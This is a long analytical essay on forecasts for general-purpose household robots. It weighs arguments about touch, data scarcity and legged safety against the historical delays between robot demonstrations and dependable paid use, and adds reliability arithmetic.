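*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay by Brooks, gives the argument behind the forecast about hands. He says that in three famous successes of machine learning, speech recognition, image labelling and text generation, engineers first put the data into a form that keeps what matters. Speech software, for example, cuts sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separates the frequencies before the network is trained. Telephone engineers had worked out long before which parts of the signal a listener needs.

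Nobody has an established way to record what a fingertip feels, store it and play it back to someone else. Yet the hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks concludes that companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoids on video of people's hands, were collecting the wrong data.

His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

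The woman still lights the match with numb fingertips. A household robot may not need to be faster than she was, and Barnett's market on Manifold allows it to take five times as long as an average person. But she could still feel the rest of her fingers and the forces in her muscles, which a robot with only cameras cannot. One of Brooks's readers also noted that she had learned the task with touch before losing it, while a network that never had touch might learn to rely on other signals from the start.

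The comparison with earlier successes is also open to question. Brooks himself writes that language models worked without the real-world experience everyone had expected them to need. Since experts misjudged which data was essential then, they may be misjudging it again.

Holson's list of tasks was a better test of whether robots need touch. Brooks cited it in the essay to show how far robots were from human dexterity, and he endorsed Holson's complaints about missing force and touch sensing. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots had done most of the tasks with wrist cameras and no sense of touch. But they failed almost half the time, so the result is much stronger evidence that robots can learn these tasks without touch than that they can do them reliably without it.

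In January 2026 Brooks wrote that learning methods had failed to speed up progress on hands with jointed fingers. Physical Intelligence's robots had no such fingers, so their results do not contradict him, but they do suggest that a home robot can manage without jointed fingers more often than he assumed. Google DeepMind's July tests of a many-fingered hand showed some progress on the harder problem of using such fingers, though the hand was much better at unscrewing a light bulb than at installing one.

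Cameras help little when the hand is out of sight. Brooks gave the example of reaching into a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. He was answering a reader who had mentioned that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks did not dispute her achievements but said her dexterity was very different from what factory work or nursing requires.

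Researchers may also find ways to collect the missing data. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving their own and feels some resistance at the joints, while touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact. Brooks considers this only a step, but if such devices became cheap, the main reason for his long timeline would weaken.

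Brooks's second objection is that developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most policies turn sensor readings from one moment directly into a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Some VLAs now generate the next step as text before they move. This provides a plan for a step like "pick up the plate", but not for the finger movements needed to turn a match between two fingers. Brooks's third claim, which he admits may not hold up, is that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

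### The 100,000-year calculation

Goldberg's objection concerns the amount of data of any kind. His calculation appears in an August 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025). A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of experience, and many people and robots working together had collected it in under a year. If $D$ is the amount of data required and $r$ is the amount collected per year, the wait is

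$$T = \frac{D}{r} = \frac{100{,}000 \text{ years of data}}{1 \text{ year of data per year}} = 100{,}000 \text{ years}$$

The first figure comes from a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, so the two sides do not dispute it. The second is also about right, since the 10,000 hours of recordings used to train π0 amount to 1.1 years.

The result depends on four assumptions:

- A general-purpose robot needs as many hours of experience as a vision-language model.
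- An hour of robot data is worth the same as an hour of reading or looking at pictures.
- Companies go on collecting data at the same rate.
- Robots learn nothing useful from any other source.

The third has the largest effect on the answer. These are the waits for the same 100,000 years of data at other rates of collection:

| Rate of collection | Wait |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year | 100,000 years |
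| 1,000 robots working eight hours a day | 300 years |
| One year of data at first, doubling annually | 17 years |
| One year of data at first, growing tenfold annually | 6 years |
| A million robots working eight hours a day | Under 4 months |

The last row is essentially Levine's reply. He told Automated that with a million robots at work, the problem would be deciding how much data to throw away. He also argued that researchers exaggerate the cost of collecting data because it is tedious and expensive by academic standards, and that it is no harder than building a bridge. But nobody will buy a million robots that don't work well, so his argument holds only if developers can get through the early stage with far less data.

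Some evidence suggests that they can. VLAs begin with knowledge from the web, which contradicts the fourth assumption. π0.5 also learned to do a few chores in unfamiliar homes with far less than 100,000 years of data. But running a household involves much more than a few chores, and Levine told Patel that robots would probably need as much experience as language models did.

Levine also measured the gap differently. He compared his company's data with the datasets used to train models on both images and text, and put the difference at a factor of 10 to 100, compared with Goldberg's 100,000. Levine did not specify his units, and he warned that robot recordings take up a lot of storage for the information they contain. The thousandfold disagreement mostly reflects the lack of an agreed way to compare the two kinds of data.

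Goldberg uses the 100,000-year figure to argue that people recording demonstrations by remote control will not be enough, not to predict how long robots will take. He also doubts two popular alternatives, simulation and YouTube video. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but in handling objects, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers cannot yet recover precise finger movements from it.

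### Reliable robots first, or general ones

Goldberg proposes putting robots into paid work sooner by combining learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers divide the problem into modules, such as one that plans a path for the arm and another that controls the motors. They can test each module separately and replace it when a better one comes along. The resulting robot does only one kind of job, but does it well enough for a customer to pay, and it collects data while working.

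His example is Ambi, whose machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data in four years. A few times an hour they drop a package and a person helps. The company then used what it had learned to develop robots that stack packages, a rather different skill.

Ambi has far more data than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's calculation, but all of it comes from handling packages, so nobody would expect its machines to clean a kitchen. This supports Levine's point that variety matters more than volume. Even by volume alone, Ambi would need about 18,000 years to close the gap at its average rate of 5.5 years of data per year.

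Both men therefore want working robots to supply the data, but they differ on how to get the first ones working. Goldberg would start with a robot that does one task reliably and add neighbouring tasks, while Levine would start with a model that can attempt many tasks and make it more reliable. Levine told The Peterman Post that jobs that look narrow tend to be more complicated than expected, and recalled that engineers in the 1990s had hoped to avoid the hard parts of self-driving by putting magnetic sensors along highways.

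So far, each approach has achieved the goal it put first, whether reliability or range. Robots that pick items in warehouses succeed more than 99 percent of the time, while π0.7 can do a much wider range of jobs less dependably. Goldberg's approach looks safer for a business in the next few years, and he claims no more for it than that. He accepts that general models trained end to end will eventually outperform conventional engineering and that general-purpose robots will become common, but he doesn't say when.

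Roboticists have argued about this at conferences for some time. Goldberg has given versions of his talk since April 2024, including at a major robotics conference in Yokohama that May and as a keynote in Rotterdam in September. According to The Robot Report, researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich wrote a companion article to his editorial, summarising the "heated debate" between supporters of more data and supporters of engineering. The article's title is a true-or-false question about whether data will solve robotics.

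No count of audience votes appears to have been published, so the debate can't be used to estimate how many roboticists take each side. The votes would not be forecasts anyway, because the question has no deadline, and Goldberg could answer "true" while still expecting to wait decades.

Goldberg's position has stayed the same since. In a September 2025 talk, *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), he said that data from working robots could bring general-purpose robots sooner. The shortage of data was still his central point in January 2026, in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

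### Legs, wheels and falling

Brooks's other main objection is to robots that walk. Like Holson, he worries that a falling humanoid's legs could injure someone. Small humanoids seem safe, but the danger rises steeply with size. A robot's mass grows with the cube of its height if its proportions stay the same, so a robot twice as tall is eight times as heavy, and Brooks concludes that it needs about eight times the energy to move in the same way.

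That is probably too low for a fall. The energy released is the robot's mass times gravity times the height through which its centre of mass drops:

$$E = mgh \propto s^3 \times s = s^4$$

Doubling the height would therefore multiply the energy by 16. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. He was once too close to Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit when it fell, and he has not gone near a walking humanoid since.

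A reply under the essay, apparently from somebody at Agility, called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely work alongside people in industrial settings. That would be about September 2027, so this is one of the few claims in the dispute that can be tested soon. Brooks told the writer not to count on it.

One unsolved problem is how to stop a balancing robot safely in an emergency. Safety standards require industrial robots to have a button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button.

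Wheels avoid most of this, and all sides seem happy to use them. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in homes on wheeled robots, and Holson prefers wheels for safety. Brooks expects that within 15 years most of the robots that companies call humanoids will have wheels, and many will have pincers or suction cups. His objection therefore barely weakens Levine's forecast, which does not require legs. It does weaken Levine's claim that mistakes in housework do little harm, which is true of a dropped plate but not of a heavy robot that falls on a child.

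Wheeled robots can't climb ordinary stairs. Brooks's 2018 prediction about robots getting around almost any US home included steps, and in January 2026 he knew of no suitable home robot that had dealt with clutter and even a single step. A wheeled housekeeping robot might work well in a flat but be confined to one floor of a house.

Many elderly people need somebody to lean on when they get out of bed, and Brooks says the lightweight humanoids that some companies now build for safety are too weak to support them. Levine puts this kind of care among the last jobs robots will master.

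### Where the forecasts really conflict

Levine, Brooks and Goldberg all use the robotaxi company Waymo to support their case. Levine cites it as proof that a technology people had dismissed as always in the future can arrive. Goldberg credits its success to combining learning, engineering and data from cars on the road. Brooks attended a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987, and notes that Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco.

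Brooks also points out how much human help the cars need. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at junctions. They were waiting for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Levine counts a robot as "out there" once it does a job competently enough for real customers. Waymo easily meets that standard, but Brooks had predicted cars that needed no remote helpers.

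Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) separates the 10 to 20 years a research idea takes to reach a solid laboratory demonstration from the decades hardware takes to spread widely. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these periods, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. Levine's 2030 date is for a first capable housekeeping robot, so slow adoption afterwards would not count against his forecast.

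| Forecaster | Earlier view | Latest view | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | Housekeeper around 2030 (September 2025) | Homes in a few years, probably under ten (2026) | None clear |
| Brooks | Dexterous hands no earlier than 2030 (2018) | Dexterity far below human level beyond 2036 (2025, repeated in 2026) | Later |
| Goldberg | Large data gap, no date (2024) | The same (January 2026) | None |
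| Holson | Home robots at least 15 years away | At least six years away (2026) | Much earlier |

If a wheeled robot with two pincers could run a single-storey flat in 2031, Levine's forecast would be off by only a year. Both parts of Brooks's forecast to 2036 could still be correct, because the robot would have neither human-like hands nor legs. Goldberg would want to know how much the robot relied on conventional engineering.

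Brooks and Levine do disagree about robots in the home. Brooks doubts that even an expensive robot will be able to get around almost any US home by 2030, which a robot housekeeper would need to do. The housekeeper Levine describes must also cook and shop. Brooks has the stronger case here, since robot cooking was still in early research in February 2026. But his explanation for the delay is now less convincing, because the robots that did Holson's tasks had no sense of touch and mostly lacked consistency.

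## Earlier periods of optimism about robots

Robotics has gone through a series of optimistic periods since the early 1980s. Each time, people saw a robot do something new and expected useful machines to follow soon. Some arrived about 6 to 19 years after the first convincing demonstration, and others have yet to arrive. The best-selling success is the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made by iRobot, which Rodney Brooks co-founded. He also co-founded Rethink Robotics, whose two-armed factory robot sold badly.

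### Home robots before and after the Roomba

In November 1983 the magazine Creative Computing surveyed the home robots then on sale. McComb (1983), in *Personal robots*, thought the industry was where personal computers had been in the early to mid-1970s, and expected programs for jobs such as vacuuming, home security and mixing drinks to be commonplace "perhaps as soon as three to five years from now".

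The robots could do very little. Androbot's Topo had no computer of its own and took commands from one nearby. Its planned successor, B.O.B., could carry a can of beer but had no arms to pick it up. Heath's Hero 1 had an arm that could lift 16 ounces, but it told drink orders apart by counting syllables, so an owner who asked for Mountain Dew would get 7-Up.

*Robotic, But Lovable* (Ohno, 2018) reports that Androbot projected $25 million in sales in 1984 and closed before its robot B.O.B. reached the market. The most advanced machine of the period, the Arctec Gemini, could map a home and recharge itself. Its maker needed to sell 300 in the first year to break even but sold only about 60 in total. Michael Fowler, one of its engineers, told Ohno that people scoffed when they heard what it could do, because they wanted a robot that washed dishes, clothes and windows. Heath sold 14,000 of the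 Hero 1, which was popular as an educational robot.

McComb was right about one of the jobs, vacuuming. The RB5X, a $1,495 robot with eight bump sensors, had an optional vacuum attachment, and McComb describes one cleaning a carpet while running into desks, chairs and people. The Roomba went on sale in 2002, 19 years later. iRobot has sold more than 50 million vacuums, and Asplund, in *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, a piece of investor research, calls the robot vacuum the only consumer robot to have found a large market. Asplund credits the simplicity of the job, the low price and how little owners had to change their habits. Vacuuming also needs no hands, and if the robot misses a patch of floor today, it will probably clean it tomorrow. Even so, iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025, after a sale to Amazon fell through.

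In January 2007, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates revived the comparison with early computers in *A Robot in Every Home* (Gates, 2007). He blamed slow progress partly on the lack of common software. Very little of the code written for one robot worked on another, so developers usually started from scratch. Microsoft offered a set of programming tools to fix this, as its version of the BASIC language had done for early computers. Gates also pointed to falling prices, with laser range finders dropping from about $10,000 to $2,000 in a few years.

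Gates gave no date and wrote that nobody could be sure the industry would ever take off. The dated forecasts in the article came from others, such as South Korea's information ministry, which hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013. That did not happen. An illustration showed a house with separate robots for cleaning floors, folding laundry, mowing the lawn, handing out food and medicine, and keeping watch. Floor cleaners were already on sale, but the laundry robot would have needed skills that no programming tool could supply. A later follow-up, Scientific American's *A Robot in Every Home?*, reported on a standard robot platform, built around Microsoft's Kinect camera, that was taking photographs at an event.

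### Towels and the problem of speed

Researchers at Berkeley got a PR2 robot to fold towels in 2010. The robot picked up a towel dropped at random on a table, found its corners by comparing several camera views, and folded and stacked it. *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues* (2010) reports success with all 50 single towels and then with a pile of five. The method relied only on the shape of the cloth, so it could cope with new colours and patterns.

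The Berkeley robot's perfect run of 50 towels is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent, but it is still better than most of the VLA results from 2025. However, the robot was slow, taking 20 minutes per towel at first and eventually a minute and a half, according to KPBS (2015), a public broadcaster in San Diego. At 20 minutes each, one robot would need over seven years of non-stop work to fold the 200,000 towels that DYNA's system folded commercially in three months. The Berkeley robot's abilities also remained narrow, and in 2015 a bundled-up sock or an inside-out baby garment could still make it fail.

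Robots that folded clothes came later. *SpeedFolding* (2022) describes a two-armed robot that learned from 4,300 example actions and folded garments from any starting position in under two minutes on average, with a 93 percent success rate. It completed 30 to 40 folds an hour, compared with 3 to 6 for earlier systems that also had high success rates. The German technology site heise reported that by about 2025, DYNA's robots were working up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries.

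Towel folding took about 15 years to get from the laboratory to paying customers, even though the success rate was excellent at the start. A useful robot needs deployment reliability, but a robot that has it can still be too slow to be useful to a laundry.

### A flexible robot that missed its marks

In 2012, Rethink introduced Baxter, a two-armed robot priced at $22,000. Scientific American reported at the time that Brooks promoted it as a technology that would transform manufacturing. Baxter was safer around people than an ordinary industrial robot, and workers could teach it new jobs without a programmer.

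Baxter's safety came from a spring between each motor and the joint it moved. The springs absorbed shocks and let Rethink use cheaper motors and gearboxes, but they also made the arms imprecise. For *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown*, Crowe (2018) interviewed a dozen former distributors and integrators, who said that Rethink's robots did not perform as advertised in factories. One distributor sold no robots in its first 12 months with Rethink. It then started selling arms from Universal Robots, a Danish competitor, and sold one in the first week.

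By September 2015 Rethink had sold about 1,000 robots, many of them to universities. Universal Robots had sold more than 8,000 by the end of that year. Rethink raised $149.5 million and shut down in October 2018.

Customers paid more for Universal's arm, which returned to exactly the same place every time. It started closer to $50,000, while Rethink's later one-armed robot cost around $26,000 with accessories, according to *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). A Michigan metalworking company bought two Baxters to load its machines, but the robots missed their target positions, and staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting. Paul Maeder, an investor who sat on Rethink's board, told ASME that manufacturers seldom move their production lines, so they cared little about how fast they could retrain a robot.

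In a 2012 talk, Brooks admitted that Baxter was a poor choice for precise work and said he didn't know whether customers would accept flexibility as a measure of a good robot. Factories mostly did not accept it. Households might value flexibility more, since they have many small jobs and no production line, but a household robot also has to do those jobs properly.

### A disaster contest and a Rubik's cube

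After the Fukushima nuclear accident, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, organised a contest for robots that could help in disasters. The finals, in June 2015, had eight tasks, including driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door and using a drill. Scientific American reported that three robots completed all eight, the winner in under 45 minutes. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, wrote in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (2015) that advances in technology were setting off a rapid increase in the variety and uses of robots. He compared this to the burst of new animal life about half a billion years ago.

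People had steered the robots remotely through much of the course. The robotics site Robohub stressed how much the robots had improved since the first trials in December 2013, when tethers caught them if they fell. But it also wrote that nobody was close to building a robot that could do such tasks autonomously.

In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations for their errors. The top six teams all made major operator errors. The winning team had trouble because its drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and another team's robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by 4 centimetres. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up. Atkeson and colleagues also found that their own robot's hardware lasted only hours, or at most days, between failures. They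 concluded that none of the machines could have coped with a real site like Fukushima.

The winning robot had wheels on its knees. The leader of its team told IEEE Spectrum that he had looked for a way to reduce the risk of falling, because walking on two legs was still unstable.

OpenAI's early ambitions for robots were close to today's. Its 2016 research plans included a robot that could do basic housework, according to 宋 (2026), *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In 2019, OpenAI showed a robot hand turning the faces of a Rubik's cube. The team had trained it in simulation while constantly varying friction, object weight and other conditions, so that the real world would seem like one more variation. The hand kept going when researchers put a glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or prodded it with a toy giraffe.

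The measured results were weaker than the video. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports ten trials. The hand could solve a cube that needed 15 face rotations 60 percent of the time, but only 20 percent of the time for one that needed 26, the worst case. The longer solution took 43 steps in all, because the hand also had to flip the cube 17 times. If every step had the same chance of success, $p$, then

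$$p^{43} = 0.2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.96$$

A robot hand that got 96 percent of its moves right would still fail to solve the hardest Rubik's Cubes four times out of five. Household jobs with many steps have the same problem, unless the robot can recover from its mistakes.

OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021. According to *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021), co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the team had expected to go very far with self-generated data and learning by trial and error, but that some components were missing. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that progress was enormous wherever data was plentiful, and that a shortage of data had been holding robotics back.

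### Driverless cars and warehouse picking

Driverless cars have the best-documented path from demonstration to service. In DARPA's first desert race, in 2004, the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. In 2005 five vehicles finished, the fastest at an average of 19.1 miles an hour. Gates cited this improvement as evidence that researchers were solving the hardest problems in robotics. Anyone who extrapolated from that year's progress would have expected a taxi service soon.

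Holson dates Waymo's driving on roads to 2009 and a ride he could buy to 2024, a gap of 15 years. But Waymo, which began as a Google project, had already opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. The delay was therefore 11 to 15 years from the first road tests, or 15 to 19 years from the 2005 race.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was for a time Waymo's main competitor. Brooks credits it with the first regular service in the centre of a major American city. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a person whom another vehicle had just hit, and disbanded the company in December 2024. Waymo still needs people for more than remote advice, and pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

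Warehouse picking progressed faster. Amazon held a contest in 2015 in which robots had to take assorted products from shelves, and by about 2021 customers were using Ambi's package-sorting machines. Ambi's machines handle packages rather than loose products, but both jobs involve grasping varied objects from a jumble. Suction cups work well for both, and someone is usually nearby to pick up whatever the robot drops. Individual suppliers can still have few robots in use. According to Sacra's investor report *Dyna Robotics*, one of the best-known picking models, Covariant's, runs on just over 100 robot arms.

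### How long the delays were

The table gives the time from the first convincing demonstration to paid, dependable use. "Dependable" means customers kept paying for the work, even if people sometimes had to help the robot.

| Task | Demonstration | Paid, dependable use | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items or packages | 2015, Amazon's contest | About 2021, Ambi | About 6 |
| Driving a taxi | 2009, Google's road tests | 2020 to 2024, Waymo | 11 to 15 |
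| Folding towels | 2010, PR2 | About 2025, DYNA | About 15 |
| Vacuuming | 1983, RB5X | 2002, Roomba | 19 |
| Disaster work by humanoids | 2015, DARPA finals | Not yet | Over 11 |
| Turning objects within a robot hand | 2019, OpenAI | Not yet | Over 7 |

Baxter and the talking robots of the 1980s are missing because they never gave a convincing demonstration of the work that customers wanted.

Leaving out the two unfinished tasks would make the delays look too short, since the slowest tasks are the likeliest to be unfinished. A standard correction from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it. Whenever a task reaches use, the estimate multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of the remaining tasks that did not. If Waymo's delay is 11 years, the share still waiting after 15 years is

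$$\frac{5}{6} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.31$$

It is 0.63 just before the 15-year point, so the median delay is 15 years. The median is also 15 years if Waymo's delay is counted as 15 years.

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence gave a fairly convincing demonstration of a robot doing a few chores in unfamiliar homes. Adding 6 to 19 years to that date puts dependable use for those chores between 2031 and 2044, with a median of 2040. This calculation gives no date for Levine's full housekeeper, because nobody has demonstrated one yet.

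The range is much less precise than it looks. If the delay for household chores came from the same distribution as the four completed delays, it would have only a 60 percent chance of falling between the shortest and the longest, a 20 percent chance of being shorter, and a 20 percent chance of being longer. The starting dates are also matters of judgement. Waymo's delay would more than double if it were measured from the 1987 freeway drive that Brooks cites. If garment folding is measured from *SpeedFolding* in 2022, the delay was only about four years before a robot was folding clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, though with remote help.

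### Whether this history applies to VLAs

The cases in the table may be unrepresentative because they are the ones people remember. A spectacular demonstration followed by a long wait is more memorable than a machine that went quietly from prototype to product in three years. Gates expected useful robots to become so specialised and common that people would stop calling them robots, and a list like this one would miss such machines. Omitting quick successes makes the typical delay look too long, but the table also leaves out many forgotten laboratory demonstrations that led to nothing, and including those would lengthen the delay. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

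Price also caused some of the delay. The Gemini cost $8,995 in 1985, which is more than $25,000 in today's money, and sensors and motors have become far cheaper since. Asplund compares the $20,000 price of 1X's humanoid with the $10,000 to $12,000 a year that an American household might pay a housekeeper, and concludes that households could afford the robot if it works nearly as well as a person. Arctec cut the Gemini's price to $6,995, but the robot still did none of the chores people asked about. Baxter also lost out despite being the cheaper choice. Low prices may shorten the wait for a capable robot, but in these cases they did not make up for poor performance.

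The most serious objection is that VLAs share what they learn across tasks, whereas every earlier robot started almost from nothing. The PR2's method of finding the corners of a towel didn't help it with a sock, and OpenAI's hand had learned to handle a cube. Sharing across tasks is why Physical Intelligence could teach its model most of Holson's challenges with little new data. One model that improves at everything could therefore replace six separate waits of 15 years with a single wait.

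DYNA was founded in autumn 2024, according to the trade magazine PlanetLaundry, and its robots were doing paid work within about a year and a half. The Berkeley team had needed roughly five years just to cut its robot's towel-folding time to 90 seconds.

General-purpose models add a further reason for optimism. According to 宋, the chipmaker Nvidia reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 percent on the robot benchmark RoboLab-120, compared with 51 percent for a specialised policy. The model needed a particular software setup to reach that score and got 66.3 percent without it. OpenAI had started a second robotics team in 2026 and disbanded it after 166 days. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) describes the move as a sign of new thinking about building general-purpose robots, since the company's ordinary models had begun to control them. OpenAI closed its first team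 because robotics lacked data. If models trained mostly on other data can now control robots, that obstacle has shrunk.

Kyle Vogt, who used to run Cruise and now runs a home-robot company, argues, as Levine does, that mistakes do less harm in homes than on roads. According to Asplund's summary, Vogt puts the required success rate at 90 to 99 percent for a home robot and at least 99.999 percent for a driverless car. This difference is a good reason not to treat Waymo's delay as typical, but robot vacuums, whose failures are also harmless, took longer than driverless taxis. The towel robot took about as long, even though it had a perfect record in 2010.

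Those two cases also suggest a reply to the argument from transfer. The delays in the table start after a robot has done the task. Transfer has clearly shortened the time before that point, since a company can now add a new skill in days. There is much less evidence that it shortens the time afterwards, when developers must make the robot fast, durable and able to cope with small changes. The robots that did Holson's tasks still failed about half the time, and a new table or sock might make them fail, much as a longer drill bit troubled the winning team in 2015. Huxiu's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) reports that GPT-6 did well at coarse movements but succeeded only 10 percent of the time on a puzzle that required precise contact.

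DYNA's speed is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the company chose a task that a robot had done successfully 15 years earlier. Folding clothes is a fairer test. Physical Intelligence showed a VLA folding laundry in October 2024, and by February 2026 Weave's robot was folding it for a laundromat, with a remote worker intervening part of the time. If such robots can fold ordinary mixed loads at a profit without that worker before late 2030, the delay will be shorter than any in the table.

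## Breadth of tasks, reliability and the size of the updates

Robots that can do more kinds of task won't necessarily do them dependably soon, as the long waits after the PR2's towel folding and Google's first road tests suggest. Forecasters can easily make this mistake about VLAs when they see robots doing more kinds of task every few months. Arithmetic can help identify forecasts that contain this mistake, because a robot that sounds nearly finished can still be far from useful.

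### From one step to a week of chores

Suppose a chore has ten steps and a robot gets each of them right 95 percent of the time. If the steps are independent and the robot can't correct a mistake, its chance of completing the whole chore is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Video of any single step would probably look flawless, but the robot would leave four chores in ten unfinished. To finish 95 percent of them, it would have to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time.

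This estimate is too low for a robot that can try again. If it notices every failed step and gets one more attempt at each, it finishes the chore 98 percent of the time. But some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be undone. If only half of the failed steps allow a second attempt, the robot finishes the chore 77 percent of the time. In an article on DYNA's napkin run, Robotics and Automation News (2025) wrote that other robot models often got into states they couldn't recover from during long runs, and that their success rates on complex manual tasks tended to level off at around 80 percent.

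Suppose a household wants five chores done a day, or 35 a week, and somebody has to step in after each failure. The table uses failure rates from earlier tests and forecasting questions. Many of the tests did not involve complete household chores, so the rows give only a sense of scale.

| Failure rate | Where it comes from | Interventions at 35 chores a week |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | Household tasks in general, AI Index | 31 a week |
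| 48% | Holson's tasks, Physical Intelligence | 17 a week |
| 5% | Limit in Manifold's household-robot market | About 2 a week |
| 1% | Limit in Metaculus' cook question | One every three weeks |
| 0.6% | Napkins, DYNA | One every five weeks |

An owner might tolerate two interventions a week, but seventeen is more than two a day, and someone has to be home for each one.

### How much a run of successes proves

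A robot with a true failure rate of 5 percent will sometimes have a long run of successes by luck. The chance of this drops below 5 percent at 59 in a row:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

It takes 59 straight successes to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a robot fails less than 5 percent of the time. If one attempt fails, it takes 93 attempts with no other failures. Even a robot that fails only 2 percent of the time has just a 30 percent chance of succeeding 59 times in a row.

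Many published tests are much shorter. Physical Intelligence ran ten trials per task when it tested π0.5 in unfamiliar homes. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. One success in a demonstration video is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 percent, and this figure doesn't account for the developer choosing which take to publish.

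A robot that does a chore once a day needs two months to make 59 attempts at it, and the result applies mainly to that home. Demonstrating a new task takes far less time, and most of Holson's tasks took Physical Intelligence less than nine hours of data collection each. Developers therefore have good reason to publish new tasks before evidence of reliability. The list of demonstrated tasks would grow faster than the evidence of reliability even if robots were improving equally quickly in both breadth and reliability.

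### Reliable napkins and unreliable sandwiches

DYNA's robot failed on about five of 850 napkins. That run is long enough to give 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate, for those napkins in that place, was below about 1.3 percent.

The company's later figures show that this may mean little elsewhere. Dyna Robotics (2026), announcing a second model called DYNA-2, reported that both models completed 99.9 percent of their tasks in real-world tests. But DYNA-2's work met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often as DYNA-1's, so DYNA-1's work met it at most about 65 percent of the time. At a new customer's site, with no extra training for either model, DYNA-1's work passed 46 percent of the time and DYNA-2's 87 percent.

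A success rate also depends on what the scorer counts as success. For π0.7, Physical Intelligence counted a cardboard box as built if the robot folded it correctly "without major damage". A factory that ships chocolates in the box may have a stricter standard.

On Holson's tasks, by contrast, Physical Intelligence's robots could make a sandwich, turn a sock inside out and wash a greasy pan, but they succeeded only 52 percent of the time on average. The household-robot market on Manifold requires both breadth and reliability, with at least five complete chores and a failure rate of no more than 5 percent.

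Meeting both conditions is harder than meeting either alone. If a robot has an 80 percent chance of reaching the standard on each of five chores by the deadline, and the chores are independent, the chance that it reaches the standard on all five is only 33 percent. If one model improves every chore at once, the chance could be close to 80 percent. VLAs make such shared progress more plausible than it was for earlier robots, but cloth, liquids and hot pans are difficult in different ways, so the real figure is probably in between. A trader who judges the market by the best single chore will set the price too high.

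### The wait for a demonstration and the delay after it

A simple model separates the two things a forecaster has to estimate:

$$T = T_{\text{demo}} + L$$

Here $T$ is the date when robots do a task dependably, $T_{\text{demo}}$ is the date of the first convincing demonstration, and $L$ is the delay between them. The forecaster must guess both $T_{\text{demo}}$ and $L$ before the demonstration, but only $L$ after it.

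If the demonstration comes five years sooner than expected, the forecast for $T$ should move five years earlier. It should move further only if the demonstration reveals something about $L$. Usually it reveals little, because a robot that works half the time could produce the same film as one that almost never fails. Brooks thinks satisfying the first few dozen customers is far easier than running the same technology at scale.

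The model also implies that someone who expected the demonstration within a year can shorten their forecast by only about a year, however impressive the video is.

Holson's revision is a test of this. His earliest date for home robots moved from about 2040 to about 2032. The main reason he gave Scientific American was that a demonstration came earlier than he expected, so he was revising his estimate of $T_{\text{demo}}$. His new date is about six and a half years after Physical Intelligence's results of December 2025. If he had always expected the same delay, his old date implies that he expected the demonstration in about 2034.

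Yet he recalled expecting robots to finish even the hardest tasks on his list within a year and a half. Perhaps he had in mind a more useful demonstration than any on the list, or perhaps he also shortened $L$, which would be justified if developers can skip the touch sensors he had thought necessary.

The historical delays ran from about 6 to 19 years, with a median of 15. Counted from December 2025, they give a range from the end of 2031 to the end of 2044, with a median at the end of 2040. Holson's 2032 is close to the start of the range, as expected for a lower limit. Reading "at least six" as "about six" would mean assuming that housework will go as quickly as warehouse picking, the fastest case on record.

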